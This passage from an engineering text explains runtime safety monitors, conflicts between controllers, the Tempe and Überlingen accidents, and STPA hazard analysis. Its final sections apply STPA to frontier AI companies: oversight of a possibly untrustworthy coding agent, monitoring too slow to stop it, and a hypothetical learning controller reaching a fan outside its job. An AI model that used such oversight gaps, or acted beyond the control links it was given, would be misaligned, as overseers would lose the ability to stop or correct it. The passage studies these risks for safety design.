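If *a* is the car's acceleration, h changes at the rate −v − va/5. Full braking, at a = −5, makes this rate zero. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes

a ≤ −5 + 2.5h/v

At 20 m/s this gives the following limits.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

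A safety filter is a program that passes on the permitted command closest to the controller's own. If the controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged at 100 m, reduces it to zero at 80 m and replaces it with braking at 60 m. The guarantee assumes that the model and the sensor readings are accurate and that the brakes always deliver 5 m/s². It also assumes continuous control, so a real filter that acts at intervals needs some extra margin.

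Finding a valid h is difficult for a machine as complex as a jet, because the limits on its actuators rule out many candidates. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, do not write h down in advance. Their program continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's current state. The state counts as safe if the manoeuvre would respect every limit and reach a known safe condition within a set time. As the aircraft nears the edge of the set of safe states, the program blends more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands.

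Singletary and colleagues tested a barrier-function controller on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on acceleration, altitude and position, and the controller enforced them every time. The researchers believe this was the first use of such a controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The tests show that the method can run in real time on a fast jet with an uncooperative pilot, but 14 scenarios are too few to establish a failure rate. The guarantee that the aircraft will stay within its limits depends on the flight model and on a backup manoeuvre that works from the states where the controller relies on it.

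### When two safety limits leave no permitted command

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the obstacle is now 40 m ahead. To stop in time, it must brake at 20² / (2 × 40) = 5 m/s² or more. Another car is following so closely that it will hit the first car if the first car brakes harder than 4 m/s², so no command satisfies both limits.

As with the telephone features, separate monitors for the two limits could each pass verification alone, because the car can brake at 5 m/s² when nobody is behind it and at 4 m/s² or less when nothing is in front.

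Half a second earlier, when the obstacle was 50 m away, the car could have braked at 4 m/s² and stopped in time without endangering the car behind. But the barrier function above is based on braking at 5 m/s², so at 50 m it requires only 3.75 m/s². To protect against both collisions, the engineers would have to use h = d − v²/8, which is based on braking at 4 m/s². The monitor for the obstacle therefore needs information about the car behind.

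Singletary and colleagues' method can handle this kind of case because a single safety function can cover several limits, for example by taking the smallest of their margins. One backup manoeuvre must then keep the system within every limit. For the car, that manoeuvre would be braking at 4 m/s², and any state from which braking would break a limit would count as unsafe.

This works only for limits that the designers included and the sensors can detect. If the other car closes in after the first car has passed the 50 m point, no command meets both limits. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², it reaches the obstacle at 8.9 m/s, and if it brakes at 5 m/s², it risks being hit from behind. The system then needs a priority rule or a requirement that it can weaken.

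### Avoiding the ground and other aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, a monitor called Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System) detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The US Air Force had started fitting the system less than two years earlier.

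Aircraft can also carry monitors that prevent collisions with other aircraft. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes two, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) and its successor ACAS X, which advise pilots to climb or descend. ACAS X is designed to keep aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

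The two kinds of monitor can require opposite actions. If an aircraft is flying towards a ridge and another aircraft is just above it, ground avoidance requires a climb and air avoidance may require a descent. Designers can resolve this conflict with a fixed order of priority. On airliners, avoiding the ground usually takes priority. A ground-proximity warning outranks a traffic advisory, and TCAS does not advise descents close to the ground. This order makes sense because the other aircraft can also move out of the way, but it does not by itself prevent a collision in the air.

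The alternative is to look for one manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and other aircraft, such as a climbing turn. Singletary and colleagues note that engineers can fuse ground and air avoidance into one system, and that recent work extends this to several aircraft and to fixed obstacles such as no-fly zones. Even a fused system needs a priority rule for when no such manoeuvre exists. Arbitration also belongs in the written requirements. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) includes it in the requirements for a ground-avoidance system, under interfaces with other aircraft electronics.

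A monitor can also conflict with the pilot. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses the term "nuisance" for an unnecessary, untimely or disruptive intervention. To avoid nuisances, it requires the recovery to use the strongest permitted command and to bring the aircraft exactly to the edge of a protected zone above the ground. The monitor therefore intervenes as late as it safely can, which suits a pilot who is flying low on purpose but limits what a second monitor can do. If air avoidance commands a change during the pull-up, the aircraft cannot climb harder or safely delay.

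### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Engineers can also prevent a conflict by switching off one of the controllers. Uber did this in its automated test cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It also had Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car automatically deactivated Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands.

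The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's system detected her well before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar first detected her and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 45 to 44 mph | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
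| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The system recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The human supervisor began to steer |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second after recognising an emergency, because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without exceeding a deceleration of 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained when the system recognised the emergency. The system was not designed to brake hard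 to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

That left the human supervisor as the main protection. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one in autumn 2017.

Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car would have given her time to get past. In the other three, it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. These results come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. When braking would have started, the car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the NTSB says the system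 could avoid or mitigate a collision with a pedestrian. The simulation suggests that Uber's cars were running without a protection that could have helped, though it does not prove that she would have survived.

Uber and Volvo had resolved the conflict by the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018. Uber's radars used a different frequency, and Volvo's braking stayed active during automated driving. The companies had also decided which system would take priority, depending on the circumstances, when both commanded emergency braking. Uber removed the one-second suppression and let its system brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

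### Simplex for several agents

A car has to account for the movements of other cars, which it can't control. Mehmood and colleagues' distributed version of Simplex gives every vehicle or robot its own advanced controller, backup controller and decision module. Each decision module uses only the states of its own agent and that agent's neighbours, and each agent switches between its two controllers independently.

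The safety condition applies to pairs. For two agents that approach each other at a relative speed Δv and can each brake at *a*, it is

distance − (Δv)²/4a ≥ minimum distance

The divisor is 4a instead of 2a because both agents brake. Two cars that approach head-on at 20 m/s each and brake at 5 m/s² need 40² / 20 = 80 m, plus the minimum distance. If only one brakes, it stops after 4 seconds and 40 m, while the other travels 80 m. They would then need 120 m just to avoid colliding before the first car stops.

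Agents that cannot agree on a joint action also need a rule for dividing responsibility for safety. Mehmood and colleagues split each pair's barrier condition in half and make each agent responsible for one half. If a pair must reduce its closing speed by 6 m/s every second, each agent must contribute 3 m/s². The pair is safe when both do so, but the split can rule out joint actions that would also be safe. If one agent can brake at only 2 m/s² and the other at 5 m/s², their combined 7 m/s² would be enough, but the first agent cannot contribute its required 3 m/s². Mehmood and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agents are identical.

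The tests of distributed Simplex were all simulations. In a flock of 15 robots, simple flocking rules alone led to several violations of the minimum distance before the group settled at around 40 seconds. With distributed Simplex, there were no violations and the flock settled at around 18 seconds. The backup controllers were in charge for only 2.47 percent of the time on average. In another test, four robots on collision courses all reached their waypoints safely. In a third, the method kept the voltages in a small power grid within limits for two seconds, but each switch between controllers caused a sudden change in voltage, so switching can disturb the process that the monitor is protecting.

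The safety theorem requires an accurate model that applies to every agent, exact readings of the neighbours' states and a recoverable starting point. Every agent must also run the scheme, and each backup controller must have at least one command that satisfies its share of all the pairwise conditions at once. An agent hemmed in by several neighbours could lack such a command, like the car between the obstacle and the follower.

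*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) makes such dependencies explicit through contracts, in which each component guarantees certain behaviour if the others meet stated assumptions. Monitors check during operation that the components meet their contracts.

Several subsystems may also draw on the same safety margin. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, study attacks in which an intruder takes over several controllers, in any order and with any overlap. Let *c* be the margin before the attack, r<sub>i</sub> the fastest rate at which false commands from subsystem *i* can use it up, and T<sub>i</sub> the time that subsystem needs to recover. The whole system stays safe if

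r<sub>1</sub>T<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>T<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>N</sub>T<sub>N</sub> ≤ c

Suppose three subsystems share a margin of 3 °C. The first can use up 0.2 °C a minute and takes 5 minutes to recover, so it can use up 1 °C. The second can use up 0.1 °C a minute and takes 10 minutes, which is also 1 °C. The third can use up 0.3 °C a minute and takes 5 minutes, which is 1.5 °C. Each is within the margin on its own, but together they could use up 3.5 °C, which exceeds it. If the third recovered in 3 minutes, the total would fall to 2.9 °C and the system would pass.

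The result assumes that attackers compromise each subsystem at most once per wave of attacks and that the system has time to regain its margin between waves. It also assumes that the normal controllers together keep the system within its margin when no attack is under way. Designers cannot rely on this last assumption when different suppliers have built the controllers for different objectives.

### Switching goals when constraints conflict

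A barrier function that keeps a robot safe can also prevent it from finishing its task. If the robot's goal lies directly behind an obstacle, the goal pulls the robot forward while the barrier pushes it back, and the robot may stop permanently. In *Conflict-Aware Switching for CBF-CLF-Based Multi-Goal Navigation*, Walia and Leahy (2026) propose that a robot with several goals switch to a less obstructed one.

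Walia and Leahy measure the conflict as the cosine of the angle between the direction away from the goal and the direction away from the obstacle. It is 1 when the obstacle lies directly on the way to the goal, 0 when the goal is off to one side and −1 when the goal and the obstacle are in opposite directions. An earlier measure squared this relation, so it could not distinguish a robot heading for an obstacle from one heading directly away. They also reduce the value with distance from the safety limit, so that distant obstacles do not trigger a switch. In their experiments with several robots, switching reduced both the completion time and the share of runs that timed out, compared with visiting the goals in a fixed order.

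The method assumes that the robot's motion follows a known model and that its goals have equal priority and can be postponed. A warehouse robot can collect another parcel first, but the organ-delivery drone has only one hospital to reach. Switching goals also does not resolve a conflict between two safety limits. The program that computes each command can relax the requirement to make progress towards the goal, but it must satisfy every barrier condition. If two of these conditions contradict each other, the program has no solution.

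### Several monitors around a neural network

Engineers often place several monitors around a controller they do not fully trust, and these layers can interfere with each other. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines an unbuilt arrangement of this kind for a hypothetical flight test, in which a neural network steers a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. Its hazard analysis checks whether each command could be dangerous if a controller gives it, withholds it, gives it at the wrong time or holds it for the wrong duration.

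Three layers protect the flight. A barrier-function filter changes the network's commands to keep the aircraft from colliding with the lead aircraft or leaving the test area. A second monitor confines the experiment to a reduced range of flight conditions and switches off the experimental controls if the aircraft leaves that range. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

The second monitor switches off the neural network and the collision filter together. If the filter commands a sharp turn away from the lead aircraft and the turn exceeds one of the second monitor's limits, the aircraft could lose its automatic collision avoidance mid-turn, even though both monitors worked as designed. The safety pilot would then have to complete the manoeuvre with very little warning.

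The plan excludes many other difficulties from the test. The lead aircraft flies a planned manoeuvre and may deviate from it only within set bounds. Flights take place in daylight and clear weather, and the safety pilot takes control if other traffic comes close. A minimum altitude rules out collisions with terrain, so ground avoidance and air avoidance cannot conflict. Hobbs and colleagues say their analysis covers only part of what an operational aircraft would need, since such an aircraft could meet terrain, traffic and bad weather on the same flight.

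## The Überlingen collision of 2002 and hazard analysis for several controllers

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. In the last minute before the collision, an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, while TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. Both aircraft descended because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

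The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, found no technical defect in either aircraft and no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the collision from the flight recorders, the radio traffic and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

### The last fifty seconds

The control centre in Zurich was handling both aircraft, which were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. It was dark and they were closing at about 700 knots, so neither crew could have avoided the other aircraft by sight.

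| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew started down, and in the same second TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot and started down |
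| 29 | The air traffic controller repeated his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS commanded the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the air traffic controller did not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no duties on that flight said that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in command answered that air traffic control was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls pulled back a little, then pushed forward again as the air traffic controller repeated the instruction to descend. The air traffic controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was coming from the left. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not already told them to descend.

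The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He followed the TCAS instruction at once, but the crew did not report it for 23 seconds. For part of that time the air traffic controller was using the radio channel to talk to the Tupolev.

The Tupolev's crew faced a direct conflict because two controllers, the air traffic controller and TCAS, were commanding their aircraft in opposite directions. There was also an indirect conflict, because the air traffic controller was sending the Tupolev down while TCAS was sending the Boeing down. Each of these commands was meant to create a difference in height, but their combined effect was to remove it. The Boeing's crew could have heard the instructions to the Tupolev on the radio, but the air traffic controller had no information about what TCAS was commanding.

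### Missing warnings on the ground

Technicians were reorganising the Zurich centre's airspace sectors that night, and the radar was running in a reduced mode that did not display the usual collision alert. The alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the impact, and the air traffic controller did not know it was off. A separate audible alarm sounded 32 seconds before the impact, but nobody in the room noticed it, and the controller had already seen the danger by then.

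The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system had a fault. The air traffic controller tried seven times to call the airport at Friedrichshafen about a delayed Airbus, which he was guiding from a second workstation on a different radio frequency. The control centre in Karlsruhe received its own collision alert 128 seconds before the impact, and staff there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with the air traffic controller first, and they could not reach him.

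To keep the aircraft the prescribed distance apart, the air traffic controller would have had to order a normal descent at least 103 seconds before the impact. Karlsruhe's first call came 13 seconds before that deadline, so with a working telephone he might have had just enough time. The main lines were working again 55 seconds before the impact, but nobody had told him. He did not answer the four calls that then came in.

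He was also working alone because a colleague had gone to rest, as was usual on quiet nights. The company's management had tolerated the practice for years, and the BFU counts this among the causes of the accident. It does not blame the reduced radar mode itself, because air traffic control has to be safe even without automatic collision alerts.

### Changes to the rules and the software

When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, their computers coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so that one climbs and the other descends. The plan depends on both crews obeying. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the Überlingen encounter and found that the first pair of commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. With a five-second reaction time and the standard rate of climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft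 would have been roughly 1,500 feet apart when their paths crossed.

The written rules were contradictory and did not make clear which command took priority. In one text, ICAO, the UN aviation agency, said that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. In another, it left the choice of action to the captain's judgement. The manufacturer described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but told pilots to follow it when the two disagreed. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, yet it also described looking out and obeying air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the ambiguity in ICAO's rules had led regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

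The danger of conflicting instructions was already known. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) was in preparation when the aircraft collided, and in the first event it describes, an air traffic controller gave an instruction opposite to a TCAS command.

ICAO now agrees that crews should follow TCAS when it conflicts with air traffic control, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot's website. This fixed priority makes sense here because TCAS coordinates its commands to the two aircraft, so a crew that disobeys its command also undermines the other crew's manoeuvre.

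The TCAS software also changed after the accident. TCAS could already reverse its commands during an encounter, but it did not do so at Überlingen, even though the Tupolev was descending against its command. EUROCONTROL repeated its simulation with a modification that engineers had developed before the accident. This time TCAS reversed its commands, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed their new command. A later version, TCAS II version 7.1, includes improved reversal logic.

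Neither change lets the air traffic controller see what TCAS has commanded. ICAO's rules already forbade air traffic controllers to redirect an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but not before. The equipment could send its commands to the ground automatically, but this function was not yet active in 2002. Without it, the air traffic controller depends on a radio call from a crew that is busy avoiding a collision.

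Crews may still obey the wrong command. In a post on a pilots' forum, Squawk7777 (2013) reproduces a summary of a Swiss investigation into an incident near Bern in June 2011. One crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to air traffic control's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. The source is second-hand, but it suggests that a clear priority rule does not by itself ensure that crews follow the right command.

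### Why a search for failed parts is not enough

Traditional hazard analysis looks for failures. Failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas explain that such methods divide a system into parts, study the parts separately and combine the results. This works if the parts operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do together.

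Suppose air traffic control leaves one conflict in 1,000 unresolved until the last minute, and TCAS fails in one encounter in 1,000. If the two are independent, both protections fail in one conflict in a million. Now suppose that in one out of ten late cases the controller contradicts TCAS and the crew follows the controller. This happens in one conflict in 10,000, a hundred times as often, even though TCAS works correctly each time. These numbers are invented, but multiplying real failure rates would underestimate the risk in the same way.

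A fault tree for the Überlingen collision could have included two failures, the broken telephone and the air traffic controller's lapse of attention. Fixing either might have prevented the accident, but it would still have been possible for TCAS and air traffic control to send both aircraft the same way.

Leveson and Thomas give a cleaner example, in which the pilot and the software both did what they were supposed to do. Some US Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft ahead and trying to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

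The sociologist Charles Perrow had offered an influential account of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In what he called a system accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. He argued that this is likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity hides the possible interactions from designers and staff, and tight coupling lets one failure lead to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought a system with both properties was very likely to have one over years or decades. He also warned that safety devices can add to the complexity, as TCAS did at Überlingen.

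Researchers who study "high reliability organisations" disagree with Perrow's pessimism and point to complex, hazardous systems with good safety records. Either way, his theory gives limited help to a designer who needs to know which interaction to prevent. It also starts from failures, and the Navy missile incident involved none.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, an accident happens when the controllers in a system do not enforce a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. This can happen, for example, because a part breaks, a requirement is missing, a controller has a wrong belief, or two sound commands do harm together. In *Intro to Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, Thomas (2024)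 says the approach treats accidents as "a control problem, not just a failure problem".

STPA is the hazard analysis method based on this model. It has four steps, which the Überlingen case can illustrate.

The first step is to define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for the system want to prevent, here the death of passengers and crew. The hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the prescribed minimum distance. The safety constraint is the reverse of the hazard and requires aircraft to keep at least that distance.

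The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of every controller, the commands it can give and the feedback it receives. The air traffic controller commands both crews and receives radar data and radio reports. Each aircraft's TCAS commands its own crew and exchanges data with the other TCAS. The diagram shows no feedback from TCAS to the air traffic controller, and an analyst could have noticed this years before the accident.

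**3. Identify the unsafe control actions.** The analyst checks whether each command could lead to a hazard in any of four ways. The table applies this check to the instruction for the Tupolev to descend.

| Type | How the instruction could be unsafe |
|---|---|
| Not given | The air traffic controller says nothing, and both aircraft stay at 36,000 feet |
| Given | He gives it while TCAS is sending the other aircraft down |
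| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | He gives it too late to keep the prescribed distance |
| Held for the wrong duration | He leaves it in force after TCAS has commanded a climb |

All four types of unsafe control action occurred that night. The air traffic controller gave no instruction until 43 seconds before the impact, which was already late. He then told the Tupolev's crew to descend, repeated the instruction after TCAS had told the Boeing's crew to descend, and never withdrew it.

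**4. The analyst works out the loss scenarios** by asking why a controller would give such a command, or why a crew would carry it out. The air traffic controller might repeat his instruction because he has no feedback from TCAS and the crew's report comes late. The Tupolev's crew might obey him because their manual ranks air traffic control above TCAS. Each scenario points to a remedy, such as an automatic link to the ground or a clearer manual.

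Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so this is not independent evidence. A more concrete result comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, quotes the published account's hindsight estimate that fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

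### Unsafe combinations of commands

Basic STPA examines commands one at a time. An analyst can include other controllers' actions in the context, as in the second row of the table above, but has to think of doing so. This is a weakness when commands are dangerous only in combination. A simple example has two yes-or-no commands, one for each aircraft to descend, and assumes that an aircraft without a command stays level.

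| Tupolev told to descend | Boeing told to descend | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Collision |
| Yes | No | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |
| No | Yes | The Boeing passes about 1,100 feet below |
| Yes | Yes | Collision |

The distances come from the height that both aircraft had lost by the time they met. Each instruction appears in one safe row and one fatal row, so nobody can judge whether one instruction is safe without knowing the other.

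Andrew Kopeikin extended STPA to cover such cases. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) starts from how human teams divide roles, hand over authority and help one another. It describes seven structural features that influence how controllers interact and nine kinds of collaborative behaviour, and uses them to analyse 101 interactions in aerospace systems.

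In his doctoral thesis, Kopeikin (2024) turned this framework into a method called STPA-Teaming. It adds the nine behaviours to the control structure, searches for unsafe combinations of commands and then looks for their causes in the way the controllers work together. The search covers four problems of authority, all of which have a counterpart at Überlingen:

- **Gaps.** The staff in Karlsruhe saw the danger but had no authority over the aircraft, while the air traffic controller in Zurich had the authority but did not see the danger in time.
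- **Overlaps.** TCAS and the air traffic controller could both command the Tupolev to change height.
- **Transfers.** The Boeing's copilot handed the controls to the captain about a minute before the collision, which left one person to fly, watch for traffic and use the radio.
- **Mismatches.** The Tupolev's instructor acted as if air traffic control had the final say, while TCAS was designed to have it.

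As with telephone features, the difficulty is the number of combinations. Two yes-or-no commands give 4 combinations, and fifteen give 32,768. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about 68 eight-hour days, without considering the order or duration of any command.

Kopeikin limits the number of combinations with an algorithm based on abstraction, which leaves out detail until it is needed. In a simplified example, five drones can each receive three commands: climb, turn and brake. These fifteen commands can be given or withheld in 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 combinations. The analyst first treats the drones as one group and asks only whether any drone receives each command, which leaves 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 combinations. Suppose only one of these is dangerous, the one in which some drone climbs, some drone turns and none brakes. The analyst then examines only that case in detail. There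 are 31 ways to choose which drones climb and 31 ways to choose which turn, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 detailed combinations. The analyst therefore examines 969 combinations in total, about 3 percent of the original 32,768.

The first pass has to be cautious, because a mistake there discards many combinations at once. An analyst of the Überlingen case who asked only whether a climb and a descent were being commanded would have found both, as collision avoidance requires. To see the danger, the analyst would also have had to ask which aircraft received which command.

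Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft fly as a team, and found causes of unsafe combinations that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. These causes concerned how the controllers collaborate, including how they coordinate and pass authority to one another, which the extension was designed to examine. The extra steps can therefore reveal more causes, but the evidence is a single case analysed by the method's developer, and finding more causes does not by itself show how many accidents the method would prevent.

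Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) work on the same problem in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*. They use another extension, STPA-Coordination, for simulators in which people work with swarms of drones.

### The heater and the cooler

The method also applies to the crew module with its two conflicting controllers. The two commands, heat and cool, again give four combinations. Heating alone is unsafe when the cabin is already too warm, cooling alone when it is too cold, and doing neither when the cabin temperature is drifting out of range. The remaining combination, heating and cooling together, is an overlap of authority.

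Whether an analyst recognises the overlap as dangerous depends on which hazards are listed in the first step. If the only hazard is a cabin temperature outside the safe range, heating and cooling together will pass, because the temperature stays at 20.5 °C. The analyst also has to list the hazard that the cooler has too little capacity left to absorb a sudden heat load. The combination then becomes unsafe if the controllers hold it for too long, because the cooler gradually uses up its reserve.

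The fourth step explains why they would hold it that long. Each controller receives only the temperature as feedback, not the other's output. Engineers could supply that missing feedback or swap the two targets. STPA leads to these remedies without any calculation of the drift, but engineers still need the equations to find the step at which the cooler runs out.

### Applications to frontier AI

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Mylius notes that these companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but do not describe a systematic way to identify hazards. He analysed a published scenario in which a language-model agent of unknown trustworthiness does research inside an AI company. Other models, automatic checks and people oversee its work, and a team of developers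 can shut it down.

Mylius went through the four steps and found several unsafe control actions for each command he examined. Some involve oversight rather than the agent. For example, the developers might shut the agent down too late, or a human auditor might approve harmful work. Evaluating the model alone would not reveal these problems. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and recommends using it alongside model evaluations. The claim is plausible, but a worked example cannot show how many of the same causes a good expert workshop would have found.

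In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a typical frontier AI company that uses coding agents internally, which they reconstructed from public documents. They wanted to prevent a state in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop AI's changes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to avoid serious damage. They decided against calculating probabilities because no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate. They also rejected fault trees and similar methods, which are used to find failed parts and a clear triggering event, because people might lose control gradually without either.

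The study combined three methods. It used STPA to examine the commands and feedback in the company, and System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to check whether the published safety frameworks describe a complete control structure. It used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine how small variations in everyday work can add up to a hazard.

STECA identified about 50 points where the public descriptions were incomplete or inconsistent. The descriptions covered access controls, monitoring and code review fairly well, but did not specify who had the authority to pause or restrict the system, who set the access policy or who reported incidents. They specified who could expand an agent's deployment but not who could reduce it. In Kopeikin's terms, these would be gaps in authority. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may have filled these gaps internally,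 so the finding concerns what outsiders can verify.

Timing was another weakness. Carlucci and colleagues assumed that monitoring could take 30 minutes to respond. An agent that acted every ten seconds would complete 180 actions in that time, so a correct order to stop could come too late, as the instruction to the Tupolev did. Using FRAM, the team also found that routine changes in working practice could gradually make safeguards less accurate and less independent of one another, even if nobody broke a rule.

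### Links that the analysts did not draw

With all these methods, analysts can examine only the links they have put into the diagram of the control structure. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same documents could draw a different structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make analysts' judgements open to inspection. That is a fair defence against the charge of arbitrariness, but analysts can still miss hazards that involve links left out of the diagram.

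Learning controllers make the problem worse, though less than one might expect. In the third step of STPA, analysts ask whether a command could be dangerous without asking why a controller would give it, so they don't need to understand the inside of a neural network to consider what would happen if it turned on the heater at the wrong time. They do need a list of the commands it can give, which is short for a heater controller but almost unlimited for a language-model agent that can write and run its own programs. Analysts have to group that agent's commands into broad categories, and a category can hide a dangerous command. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the analysis as systems grow. They could list more scenarios, but if they worked from the same diagram as human analysts, they would miss the same links.

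Suppose the crew module also has a ventilation fan, and the heater controller is a learning system that can change the fan's speed. The analysts draw only the line from this controller to the heater, since heating is its job. During training, the controller learns that slowing the fan keeps warm air in the cabin and saves power. But the fan also removes the carbon dioxide that the crew breathe out, so slowing it lets the gas build up. The analysts could check every combination of heating and cooling and still miss this hazard, because the link between the controller and the fan did not exist in practice until the controller learned to use it.

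Engineers can reduce this risk by including in the diagram every setting a controller can change, even those outside its intended job. The module's diagram would then have shown the line to the fan from the start, and the engineers could have blocked the controller's access to the fan. They would also need to repeat the analysis whenever someone retrains a controller or gives it a new tool. Even then, two permitted commands may interact through a property of the cabin that nobody thought to include.

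## Fast failures among automatic systems in markets and power grids, 2010 to 2025

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour in what is now called the Flash Crash. On 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed less than 90 seconds after the first plant disconnected. In both cases, many automatic controllers acted on the same system, and most followed rules that made sense on their own.

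Markets are useful here because exchanges record every order and trade, so investigators could follow the interaction between automatic systems second by second. Markets are not safety-critical in the physical sense, because a bad trade costs money but does not injure anyone.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

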